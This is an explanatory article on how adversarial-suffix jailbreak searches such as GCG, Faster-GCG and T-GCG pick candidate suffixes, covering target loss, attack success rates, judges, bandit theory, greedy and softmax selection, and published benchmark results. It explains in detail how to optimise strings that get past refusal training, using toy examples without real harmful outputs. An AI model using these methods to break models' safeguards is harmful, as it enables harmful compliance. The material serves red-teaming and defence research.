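# How searches for adversarial prompt suffixes choose their candidates: exploration and exploitation

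## What is an adversarial suffix search, and which choices does it have to make?

A large language model reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens that makes the model answer such a request when added to the end of it. The search changes only the suffix, which doesn't have to make sense to a human reader.

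Researchers look for these strings with a program that tries many suffixes, scores each one and builds on some of them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced what became the standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which changes one token at a time and always continues from the best replacement it has tested. GCG found a working suffix for 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna-7B, a small open model of the time. Two of the three older methods in the same comparison succeeded on 4 and 11 requests.

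A search can refine the best suffix it has, which is called exploitation, or it can work on suffixes that score worse or that it has never tried, which is called exploration. Every search has a budget, counted in steps, model queries or arithmetic operations, so more exploration leaves less for exploitation.

### How a search scores a suffix

The researcher wants a full answer to the request, but a full answer is a poor target for optimisation because many different answers would do and nobody can write them all down in advance. Zou and colleagues therefore aim only for the opening of the answer, a sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it. For example, if a developer has trained a toy model to refuse all questions about tea, the target for a request about brewing a pot could be "Sure, here is how to brew tea". They hope that a model that begins this way will go on to answer the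 request.

The target loss measures how unlikely the model finds that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, s, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the request together with any text the chat program wraps around it, *s* is the suffix, and *t*₁ to *t*ₕ are the tokens of the target opening. Suppose the opening has three tokens, and with one suffix the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the loss is about 4.6. A second suffix raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which raises the product to 0.2 and lowers the loss to about 1.6. The search tries to make the loss as low as possible, and it would be zero if the model gave the target opening a probability of 1.

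The loss is only a proxy for success, and a suffix can achieve a low loss without getting the model to comply. Zou and colleagues note that if the target were the single word "Sure", a suffix could reach it by changing the subject and asking for a joke. A very low loss on one request is also weak evidence that a suffix will work on others. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote new search algorithms, compared methods on a safety filter. A well-known GCG variant reached a loss of 0.02 on the request used for development, then succeeded on 48% of 40 new requests. One of the agents' methods reached a higher loss of 0.13 but succeeded on 80%.

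The same project shows that search algorithms can be compared without harmful text. For most of its development work, the target was ten tokens drawn at random, which a 15-token suffix had to make the model output. Because random tokens have no overall meaning that the suffix could exploit, a low loss reflects the quality of the search.

### What the searcher can see

With white-box access, the searcher has the model's weights and can compute the exact target loss for any suffix. The searcher can also compute the gradient of the loss, which estimates how the loss would change if one token replaced another. With black-box access, the searcher sees only the model's responses. Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024) work this way in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*. They send a request with a suffix and have a separate classifier rate the model's answer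 between 0 and 1.

Such scores are noisy because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by its sampling temperature. The same suffix can succeed on one try and fail on the next. The white-box loss doesn't have this noise, because it is computed from the model's probabilities, which are the same every time.

A searcher without access to a model's weights can also optimise a suffix on an open model and then try it on the closed one. A suffix transfers if it works on a model other than the one used for the search. Zou and colleagues optimised a handful of suffixes on small open models and tested them on 388 requests, counting a request as a success if at least one suffix worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Developers have long since replaced all three models, so the differences between them are more informative than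 the exact rates.

### What counts as a success

The usual measure of a search is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the model's output turns out to be the unwanted behaviour. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for one behaviour *y* as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where the *x*ᵢ are the *N* prompts the search has produced, *f* is the model under test, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

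The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the judge. The simplest judge is a keyword test, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a nonsense answer passes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 such phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "Hello!". In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on a small Qwen model and found that 93.3% of attacks succeeded by the keyword test, but only 62.6% did when GPT-4o judged the answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the model generates can shift a keyword-based ASR by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different numbers.

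Papers also define attack success rate (ASR) differently, so their figures are often not comparable. Jawad and colleagues, for example, report the share of requests for which the best suffix works in at least 20% of repeated trials, so a request counts as a success even if its best suffix fails three times out of four.

Two sets of requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, recur throughout this literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built to test GCG, has 500 harmful strings that the search must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, for which any real attempt at compliance counts as a success. HarmBench came a year later and aimed to standardise evaluation, after its makers had counted at least nine incompatible set-ups in earlier work. It has 510 behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 with images, split into 100 for tuning a method and 410 for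 testing it. Its main judge is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters that the team trained for the purpose. The judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result is wrong (code that does not run, for instance), so that the score measures a model's willingness to comply rather than its competence.

HarmBench also tries to include requests where an answer would matter. One team member sampled 20 requests from each of several sets and tried to satisfy them with an ordinary Google search. This worked for half of the AdvBench sample and for none of HarmBench's contextual requests, which each come with a specific text. The check was small, but it suggests that a high ASR on AdvBench is weaker evidence of real danger than it seems.

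### Why defenders run these searches

Developers want to find a model's failures before its users do. People can look for them by hand, a practice called red teaming, but Mazeika and colleagues argue that manual work cannot cover the range of unusual inputs a deployed model will receive.

The failures are also useful for training. The HarmBench team kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, updated them with GCG while the model trained, and taught the model to refuse them. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to this model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the most resistant open models. The gain was smaller against attacks that did not resemble GCG. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for safety work because it combines attacks with training.

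Finally, defenders should care how a search picks its candidates, because a weak search can make a defence look strong. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model hardened against prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document hijack the model. In a test whose target was the single word "Hacked", the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time even after careful tuning, and the best method from *Claudini* succeeded every time. An ASR is a lower bound, because it measures what one search found within one budget, and a better search may find more.

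### Too many suffixes to try

Jawad and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-token suffixes. Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes, for which the same vocabulary allows 10⁸⁰. Their GCG runs tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. No search can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, so every method samples them.

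The search repeatedly proposes candidates, which are suffixes it may evaluate. It evaluates them by target loss or by a judge's score, then uses a selection rule to choose which to keep for the next round. Some searches keep one suffix, called the incumbent, while others keep a pool of several. The search has to trade off exploration against exploitation at five points in this process.

Exploration and exploitation compete even before the search has measured anything, because it must choose which edits to propose. A 20-token suffix has about 200,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token. A white-box search can rank them by gradient, but the gradient is a linear approximation, so a search that tries only the top-ranked edits relies on a rough estimate. Trying lower-ranked edits uses up evaluations but may find one that the estimate undervalued. Jawad and colleagues, whose search doesn't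 use gradients, replace random tokens at random positions, then use a small neural network, trained on earlier results, to predict which variants are worth querying.

The search must then choose which evaluated candidate to keep. If three candidates have target losses of 3.1, 3.3 and 3.9, GCG keeps the first. But edits to the first may barely lower its loss, while a single edit to the second could bring it down to 1.5, and the current losses can't be used to predict this. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the candidates a GCG-style search passes over usually receive no further budget, so there is no record of where they would have led. Tan and colleagues instead draw the next incumbent at random, giving candidates with lower losses a higher probability.

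A search that keeps a pool of suffixes also has to choose which one to extend. The suffix with the best record is the safe choice, but one that the search has barely tested might be better, and only more testing can show whether it is. Jawad and colleagues choose with an upper confidence bound, a rule that adds a bonus to the scores of rarely tried suffixes.

A researcher can also choose which runs to continue. GCG samples its candidates at random, so runs from the same starting suffix diverge, and a researcher can start several and drop the less promising ones. Xiao and colleagues start ten runs of 30 steps each and continue four of them for another 50 steps each, which takes 500 steps in total, the same as one long run.

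Someone then has to choose which suffix to report, and the last one found is not always the best. When Zou and colleagues tracked a long run, transfer to other models improved during the first half and then declined, although the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. In the black-box case, noise makes the choice harder. If 1,000 nearly worthless suffixes each have a 2% chance of success on any try, about 20 will succeed when each is tested once. To avoid accepting such suffixes, Jawad and colleagues query the model 30 times for each finalist. This gives more confidence in old suffixes but leaves fewer queries for trying new ones.

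### The bandit problem, and where suffix search departs from it

Mathematicians have long studied a simplified form of this choice, called the multi-armed bandit problem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces it to a 1933 paper by Thompson. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, and each pull of an arm reveals something about that machine only.

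A bakery with three window displays faces the same problem. It can put up one display a day and wants to sell as many loaves as possible. It sold 40 and 44 loaves on its two days with display A, and 30 on its only day with display B, when it may have rained. It has never tried display C. Putting up A again is exploitation, and trying B or C is exploration. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the trade-off as a balance between staying with the option that gave the highest rewards in the past and exploring others that might give higher rewards in the future.

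The standard measure is regret, the gap between what the player earned and what the best arm would have earned over the same rounds. If C would sell 50 loaves a day and A sells 42, a bakery that stays with A for 30 days has a regret of 240 loaves. Lin (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing*, explains that a player who only exploits may never discover the best arm, while one who only explores never uses what the pulls have revealed to earn more.

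A suffix search resembles a bandit problem in which each suffix is an arm and its score is the payout, and Jawad and colleagues set up their method this way. The fit is loose, because the bakery can try every display once before it starts to favour any, but a search with 10⁴⁰ arms could never finish that first round.

*Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) studies a version closer to this situation. At each step the player either pulls a known arm again or draws a new one from an endless supply, and is judged only on the quality of the single arm named at the end. Drawing many arms raises the chance that a good one is among them, but leaves fewer pulls to identify it. The right balance depends on how rare good arms are. When they are fairly common, the paper's algorithm draws a number of arms that grows with the square root of the number of pulls. When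 they are very rare, it draws nearly as many arms as it has pulls, so it barely tests most of them.

Even this model assumes that new arms arrive independently of the old ones. In a suffix search, new arms are mostly edited copies of suffixes the search already has, so what it keeps now determines what it can find later. A poor suffix can be worth keeping because edits to it may produce better ones, which has no counterpart in the bakery. Exploration also has a different purpose. In a white-box search, retesting a suffix gives the same loss, so exploration can only reduce uncertainty about what further edits will produce.

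The goal differs as well. The bakery cares about total sales, whereas a suffix search can fail thousands of times at no cost beyond the budget if it ends with one suffix that works. The paper that gave this variant its name, *Extreme bandits* (2014, posted online in 2026), scores a player by the largest single payout rather than the sum:

$$G_n = \max_{t \le n} X_{I_t,\,t}$$

where *I*ₜ is the arm chosen at time *t* and *X* is what it paid. Compare an arm that pays 6 every time with one that pays 1 nine times out of ten and 20 on the tenth. The first has the better average, 6 against 2.9. A player with 30 pulls who needs one high score should choose the second. Rules designed for averages can therefore be clearly the wrong tool, as *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) warns.

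Researchers often want a universal suffix, one that works on many requests. The score of each suffix is then an average over those requests, and the goal is to find the suffix with the highest average. A suffix that does very well on one request but fails on the rest is no use.

*Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) links extreme bandits to restarting a randomised search, where each restart is useful only if it beats the best solution so far. The paper also reports a theorem that, under a general definition of regret, no policy is guaranteed to do as well in the long run as a player who knew the best arm from the start. Theory therefore can't guarantee that any rule for suffix search will work, so the evidence for any particular rule has to come from experiments.

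## How does greedy search choose the next suffix, and where does it get stuck?

Greedy selection keeps only the candidate with the best current score. GCG is the best-known suffix search that works this way, and many later methods change just one part of it.

### One step of GCG

GCG starts from a placeholder suffix, usually a row of exclamation marks, and repeats the same step several hundred times. Zou and colleagues define the step as follows:

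1. The program computes the gradient of the target loss at every position of the suffix. From this it estimates, for each token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
2. At each position it keeps the *k* tokens with the most favourable estimates. With *k* = 256, a 20-token suffix has a shortlist of 5,120 single-token swaps.
3. It draws a batch of 512 swaps from the shortlist at random. Every position has the same chance, and so does every shortlisted token at that position.
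4. It runs the model on each of the 512 resulting suffixes, computes the exact target loss, and makes the suffix with the lowest loss the new incumbent.

The main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt, an older method, is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same batch over all positions. This made a large difference when Zou and colleagues used both methods, with the same number of evaluations, to try to make a model output exact strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama 2 7B Chat, against 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

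### Why the gradient only proposes

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. Let *E*ᵥ be the embedding of token *v*, and let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position *i* of the suffix *s*. The estimated effect of putting *v* at that position is

$$\mathcal{L}(s_{i \leftarrow v}) - \mathcal{L}(s) \approx (E_v - E_{s_i})^{\top} g_i$$

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current token is (1, 0), the candidate is (0, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3). The candidate's embedding minus the current one is (−1, 2), and the dot product of this difference with the gradient is −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1, so the loss is predicted to fall by 1.1. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every position, and estimating the effect of every possible swap then takes little extra computation. Computing the exact losses would require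 running the model for each swap.

The formula estimates the loss after a swap by extending the slope at the current token in a straight line. The estimate can be wrong because the new token may be far away, where the slope can be quite different. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that activates a chosen feature inside a model, notes that GCG relies on the assumption that the gradient predicts what a discrete swap will do.

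The gradient is a poor predictor of how much loss a swap will produce. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked 640 swaps by gradient and by exact loss. The coefficient of agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, so the gradient's order within the shortlist is close to worthless. The test used a one-token suffix and covered only swaps already on the shortlist, so the gradient may still be useful for separating the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary.

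This is why GCG uses the exact loss to make the final choice. A poor estimate can waste an evaluation or keep a good swap off the shortlist, but it can't make GCG choose a worse swap over a better one in the same batch. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested how much imprecision the method tolerates by replacing the gradient with a prediction from a simple linear model and leaving the rest of GCG unchanged. On HarmBench requests, the attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen2.5-3B was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. For Llama 2 7B, it was 19.4% with predicted gradients and 17.2% with exact ones. Both differences are within the margin of error.

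Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, dropped the gradient entirely. Their variant first tries one random replacement at each position, then uses the rest of the step's evaluations on the position where the loss fell most. This change roughly halved the number of evaluations GCG needed to make Vicuna-7B output exact strings when gradients were kept, and the gradient-free version still did about 30% better than the original GCG.

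### A step on a three-token suffix

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a search against the toy model that refuses questions about tea has the incumbent "lamp green seven", with a target loss of 3.0. The shortlist has two tokens for each of the three positions, which makes six possible swaps, and the batch holds four.

| Swap | Estimated change | In the batch? | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
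| lamp → river | −0.9 | yes | 3.4 |
| lamp → cloud | −0.4 | no | 2.9, never computed |
| green → oval | −0.7 | yes | 2.8 |
| green → soft | −0.3 | yes | 2.5 |
| seven → maybe | −0.6 | no | 1.9, never computed |
| seven → north | −0.2 | yes | 2.9 |

The swap with the best estimate, "river", raises the loss. "Soft" has the second-worst estimate but the lowest loss in the batch, so "lamp soft seven" becomes the incumbent. The probability of the target opening rises from about 5% to about 8%. The best swap on the shortlist is "maybe", but it was not in the random draw.

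The search may draw "maybe" at a later step, but by then it will be testing "lamp soft maybe", whose loss can differ from that of "lamp green maybe". A token's effect depends on its neighbours, so a token that would have helped at one step may not help at a later one.

### The random batch is a form of exploration

GCG randomly samples the candidates it tests, then greedily keeps the best one. The token ranked 256th at a position has the same chance of entering the batch as the token ranked first.

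Li and colleagues tried settings between this uniform draw and testing only the top-ranked swaps. In their method, a token ranked *r* out of *K* enters the batch with probability

$$P(r) \propto (K + 1 - r)^{1/\tau}$$

where *τ* is a temperature. Near zero it leaves only the top-ranked tokens, and at very high values every token is equally likely, as in GCG. With *K* = 32 and *τ* = 0.1, the second-ranked token is 73% as likely as the first, and the tenth only 4% as likely.

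On Llama 2 7B, with the rest of the method in place, the average final loss was 0.292 and the success rate 64.2% when the search took only top-ranked tokens, 0.309 and 63.9% when it drew tokens uniformly, and 0.268 and 66.0% at *τ* = 0.1. A little randomness worked best, although a gap of about two percentage points is small for a test on 100 requests.

GCG explores only within a step. After picking the new incumbent, it discards the other 511 suffixes and their losses. In the toy example, it discards "lamp oval seven" (loss 2.8) and "lamp green north" (loss 2.9), even though both improved on the old incumbent. A full run computes 256,000 losses and uses almost all of them only once, to rule out a candidate as the best in its batch.

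### Where the search stalls

Suppose the current suffix, "lamp soft seven", has a loss of 2.5, and every single-token swap raises the loss to 2.7 or more. For example, "river soft seven" has a loss of 3.1 and "lamp soft maybe" has a loss of 2.7. Making both changes would give "river soft maybe", with a loss of 1.0, but the search changes only one token at a time. The current suffix is therefore a local minimum under single-token swaps, and a search that accepts only improvements will never leave it.

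GCG as Zou and colleagues wrote it is slightly less rigid, because it never compares the best candidate in a batch with the current suffix. If the best candidate is "lamp soft maybe", GCG moves there even though the loss rises from 2.5 to 2.7. From there, "river soft maybe" and the previous suffix, "lamp soft seven", are each one swap away. With 512 draws from 5,120 shortlisted swaps, any given swap has about a 10% chance of entering the next batch. If that batch includes the swap back to "lamp soft seven" but not the swap to "river soft maybe", the search may well go back.

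A step can also fail to improve the loss even when better swaps exist, because they were not on the shortlist or not in the batch. This looks the same as a local minimum.

The evidence that real searches get stuck is indirect. Zou and colleagues tracked a long run in which the loss fell steeply in the first half and then flattened. A stuck search would produce this curve, but so would a search that had already found the easy improvements.

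The effect of the starting point suggests more strongly that greedy search gets stuck. Hayase and colleagues usually began with a prompt that repeated the target string, which solved 28% of their 574 targets before any search. When they started from random tokens, the search succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 targets. They contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, where the starting point barely matters. If greedy search could easily leave a poor region, a random start would slow it down but not make it fail on most targets. However, these runs had a budget of one dollar per target, and some of the failed ones might have succeeded with a larger budget.

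Greedy selection has a similar weakness in *AdvPrompter* (2024), a related method that trains a language model to write readable suffixes and builds each one token by token. Taking the lowest-loss token each time often led to a worse final prompt, and extending several partial suffixes in parallel improved the results significantly.

Plain GCG's failure rate depends heavily on the model. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran it on 100 AdvBench requests and five open models, with GPT-4 as the judge. It succeeded on 94% of requests for Mistral 7B, 91% for Vicuna-7B, 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, 40% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 11% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When it failed, the search may have got stuck, run out of steps, or reached a low loss without producing compliance, or there may have been no working suffix to find.

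For Qwen, at least some of the failures were avoidable. Eddoubi and colleagues ran the same search with the optimised tokens in front of the request instead of behind it, and the success rate rose from 45% to 60%. The same greedy method therefore succeeded on at least 15 requests where the suffix search had failed. A researcher can also restart a stalled search from scratch, but each run must then be shorter.

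### Testing the same suffix twice

GCG keeps no record of what it has tested, so it sometimes repeats an evaluation, which adds no information. This can happen even when the search isn't cycling through the same suffixes. For example, if the current suffix is "lamp soft seven", replacing "soft" with "oval" gives "lamp oval seven", which the search tested one step earlier.

Li and colleagues found that 5.9% of GCG's evaluations were of suffixes it had already tested. This is an average over five requests, with 100 steps each and batches of 64, so it is only a rough estimate for longer runs with larger batches.

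Faster-GCG stores every suffix it has evaluated. If a draw produces one of them, the program discards it and draws again until the batch has 64 new suffixes. Faster-GCG also uses the temperature-controlled draw and penalises tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, because the gradient is least reliable there. The penalty raised the agreement between estimated and exact rankings from 0.044 to 0.285.

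The 2026 revision of the paper compares the two methods on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Both methods ran for 500 steps with 20-token suffixes and batches of 64. Two judge models graded each answer from 0 to 1, so the ASR here is an average grade rather than a share of successes.

| Model | GCG | Faster-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7% | 54.2% |
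| Gemma 3 4B | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| Average | 65.8% | 69.5% |

Faster-GCG also reached a lower loss on all five models. The paper's headline figure of 78.1% comes from another version, which uses 40-token suffixes and puts them before the request, so most of the increase from 65.8% is unrelated to how the search picks candidates.

Li and colleagues also claim that Faster-GCG needs only an eighth as many evaluations as GCG. On Llama 2 7B, Faster-GCG scored 66.0% with batches of 64, about the same as GCG's 65.5% with batches of 512. Faster-GCG took 7 minutes per request and GCG took 49. When both methods used batches of 512, Faster-GCG's lead shrank from 7.8 points to 1.7. Choosing candidates carefully helps most when the search can test only a few, because a large batch makes up for a poor shortlist.

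Avoiding repeats alone can't explain much of this, because 5.9% of a batch of 64 is fewer than four evaluations. But when Li and colleagues removed the record and kept the other two changes, the ASR on Llama 2 7B fell from 66.0% to 42.2%, well below plain GCG. The likely reason is that the other changes make the search exploit its estimates more, concentrating the draws on a few favoured swaps, so without a record it keeps drawing the same ones. The paper doesn't test plain GCG with the record alone, so how much that would help is unknown.

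### Keeping the best few

A record of the suffixes already tried stops the search from repeating itself, but doesn't give it another suffix to work from when the current one stops leading to improvements. Hayase and colleagues keep a buffer of the best suffixes, 128 of them in their main experiment. At each step, their search takes the best suffix in the buffer and generates 8,192 one-token variants. A small local model ranks the variants, and the search measures the exact loss of the top 32 on the target model. A variant with a lower loss than the worst suffix in the buffer replaces it.

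In the toy example, a buffer of three would hold "lamp soft seven" at 2.5, "lamp oval seven" at 2.8 and "lamp green north" at 2.9. If variants of the first bring no improvement, the search can return to the second.

It is unclear whether Hayase and colleagues' search does this. Their text describes a buffer of unexplored suffixes, which implies that a suffix leaves once the search has extended it, but their pseudocode never removes it. Under the pseudocode, the search keeps extending the best suffix it has found until it finds a better one, and the other 127 suffixes in the buffer don't affect what it tries next.

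The buffer reportedly cut the total cost of the attack by about 30%, because it lets the search reject some suffixes early. In this setting, the searcher pays to measure the target loss one target token at a time, and the running total can only grow. The worst entry in the toy buffer has a loss of 2.9, so if the first two target tokens already bring a new suffix to 3.1, the search can stop measuring it. A smaller buffer would allow earlier stopping but leave fewer alternatives.

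With a budget of 20 cents per target, the full method made a version of GPT-3.5 output 86.0% of the target strings. That figure also reflects the favourable starting prompt and direct access to the target model's probabilities. Hayase and colleagues report no run without the buffer, so their results don't isolate the buffer's effect on success. Even if each suffix leaves the buffer after its turn, the search is still greedy about order, because it won't extend "lamp green north" while any suffix with a lower loss is waiting.

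## Does it help to keep a worse-scoring suffix, as softmax selection sometimes does?

A stalled greedy search can restart or continue from a candidate that isn't the best in its batch. Softmax selection picks the candidate at random, favoring those with lower loss, so the search often continues from a slightly worse candidate but rarely from a much worse one.

### How the temperature sets the odds

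From a batch of *B* candidates, softmax selection makes candidate *b* the next incumbent with probability

$$P(s_b) = \frac{\exp(-\mathcal{L}(s_b)/T)}{\sum_{m=1}^{B} \exp(-\mathcal{L}(s_m)/T)}$$

where *T* is the temperature. The minus sign gives low losses the higher probability. Suppose a batch has three candidates, with losses of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.40. Their chances depend on the temperature as follows:

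| Temperature | Loss 1.00 | Loss 1.05 | Loss 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| 1 | 38% | 36% | 26% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the best candidate's chance of being chosen approaches 100%, and the rule becomes greedy selection. The higher the temperature, the closer the chances get to equal and the less the losses influence the search, with that influence approaching zero as the temperature rises without limit.

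The selection probabilities depend only on the gap between each candidate's loss and the lowest loss, divided by the temperature, so adding 5 to all three losses would leave the table unchanged. A gap of 0.05 all but decides the choice at a temperature of 0.01 but barely affects it at a temperature of 1. A researcher therefore can't judge a temperature without knowing how far apart the losses in a typical batch are.

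Batch size matters too, because a temperature that adds a little variety to a small batch can make a search with large batches close to random. Suppose one candidate has a loss of 1.00 and 99 others have a loss of 1.20. At a temperature of 0.1, each of the others is only 14% as likely to be picked as the best, but there are so many of them that the search picks the best only 7% of the time. With 511 others, as in GCG's usual batch of 512, it picks the best about 1% of the time.

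At a sensible temperature, softmax selection sometimes picks a slightly worse suffix but rarely passes up a much better one. In the toy search about tea, GCG could loop between "lamp soft seven" (loss 2.5) and "lamp soft maybe" (2.7). Suppose it has just moved to the second, and the next batch holds only "lamp soft seven" and a new suffix, "lamp north maybe", with a loss of 2.7. GCG returns to "lamp soft seven". Softmax selection at a temperature of 0.2 does so 73% of the time and tries the new suffix 27% of the time, so it will soon break the loop. If the batch also contained "river soft maybe", with a loss of 1.0, softmax selection would take it more than 99% of the time.

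A search that sometimes moves to a worse suffix can end on one, so it should store the best suffix it has seen separately from the current one.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a chatbot picks its next word using the same formula, with the model's token scores in place of losses. This sampling temperature is independent of the search's temperature, so a search can pick its suffixes very randomly while the model under test always gives its most likely answer. Some evolutionary methods also use the formula to pick parents from a pool.

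### Simulated annealing and Gumbel-softmax

Two other techniques have a temperature, and papers on suffix search sometimes borrow their names.

Simulated annealing considers one proposal at a time. The program accepts any proposal that lowers the loss. If a proposal raises the loss by Δ, the program accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, and otherwise keeps the current candidate. A proposal that raises the loss from 2.5 to 2.7 has a 37% chance of acceptance at a temperature of 0.2 and about a 1 in 22,000 chance at 0.02. The temperature starts high and falls during the run, so the search accepts worse candidates more readily early on than later. *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) applies the technique to image classifiers and credits it to a 1983 paper by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. It explains the name by analogy with a heated material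 that reaches a low-energy state if it cools slowly.

Softmax selection compares the candidates in a batch with each other and always moves to one of them, whereas annealing compares a single proposal with the current suffix and may keep it. They still differ at low temperatures, where softmax selection takes the best candidate in the batch but annealing accepts any improvement it draws, however small. *The Spherical Grasshopper Problem* (2023), which tests annealing against a greedy algorithm on a mathematical problem, makes this point and adds that annealing needs more steps and a well-chosen cooling schedule.

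Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the token at each position with a weighted mixture of all tokens instead of choosing between candidates. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights a little at a time. The temperature sets how close each mixture is to a single token. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes a search over soft suffixes of this broad kind. When the optimisation ends, the program takes the highest-scoring token at each position and tests the resulting suffix on the model, because a mixture that works may stop working once rounded to real tokens.

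### GCG with two temperatures

Tan and colleagues added softmax sampling to GCG at two points and called the result T-GCG.

At each position, T-GCG draws a shortlist of 256 tokens from the whole vocabulary, with probabilities that follow a softmax over the gradient estimates, rather than taking the 256 tokens with the best estimates. The temperature for this draw starts at 0.01 and falls by 4% at each step, reaching about three millionths after 200 steps. T-GCG then builds a batch of 100 random swaps from the shortlists, much as GCG does.

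The other temperature controls which suffix the search keeps. Tan and colleagues set it to α times the loss, where α is a small constant, so the search becomes greedier as the loss falls. Their method picks a suffix from a batch without comparing it to the old one, so it is closer to softmax selection than to simulated annealing, which is what they call it.

The T-GCG experiments used AdvBench requests and one model, Llama 3.2 1B. Results are averages over ten runs per request, with standard deviations in brackets.

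| Search | ASR, keyword test | ASR, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.005 | 73.6% (4.8) | 37.8% (5.3) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.01 | 66.9% (3.6) | 31.8% (3.8) |

With the smaller α, T-GCG succeeds about five points more often than plain GCG by the keyword test, which checks only for refusal phrases, but not when GPT-4o judges whether the answers are harmful. With the larger α, which makes the search more random, T-GCG's success rate as judged by GPT-4o is eight points lower than plain GCG's.

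Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary and expect that better tuning of α could raise both figures. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it changed both temperatures at once, and one may have helped while the other hurt. The runs were also short, and a search that keeps worse suffixes in order to find better ones later may need more than 200 steps to show a benefit.

The temperatures were also very low. At a loss of 1.00, an α of 0.01 gives a temperature of 0.01. The top row of the table above shows that at this temperature, the best of three candidates is chosen 99% of the time. An α of 0.005 makes that choice even more likely. Unless a batch contains many near-ties, T-GCG at these settings chooses its incumbent almost greedily. Tan and colleagues don't report how often it kept a worse suffix.

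A second experiment also found no benefit from sampling. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG with softmax sampling as a control, to check that the gains of its own method didn't come from softmax. The control succeeded on 55% of requests, the same as plain GCG, and took an average of 687 steps against 702. It seems to use sampling only to propose tokens and still continue from the candidate with the lowest loss, so it provides little evidence about whether keeping worse suffixes helps.

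Xu and colleagues' own proposal rule did better, at 65% and 620 steps. It addresses a flaw in the gradient estimate, which multiplies a token's distance from the current one by its alignment with the direction that lowers the loss. A token at distance 10 with an alignment of 0.5 scores 5, and a token at distance 4 with an alignment of 0.9 scores 3.6, so GCG ranks the distant, poorly aligned token higher. Xu and colleagues first shortlist tokens by alignment alone, then apply a softmax to the full estimate. The control used the same kind of sampling, so the ten-point gain comes from the better shortlist.

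### Why a low loss can still end in a refusal

One reason to keep a worse-scoring suffix is to escape a local minimum. Another is that the score may rank the suffixes incorrectly.

In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) looked at suffixes that had reached a low loss on Llama 2 7B Chat and still failed. With these suffixes, the model ranked every token of the target opening at or near the top except the first, which it ranked much lower.

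The target loss scores each token as if all the earlier ones were already in place. A suffix can therefore have a low total loss because it makes the rest of the opening nearly certain, even though the model still prefers to start with "Sorry". Once the model has written "Sorry", the low loss on the later tokens is irrelevant.

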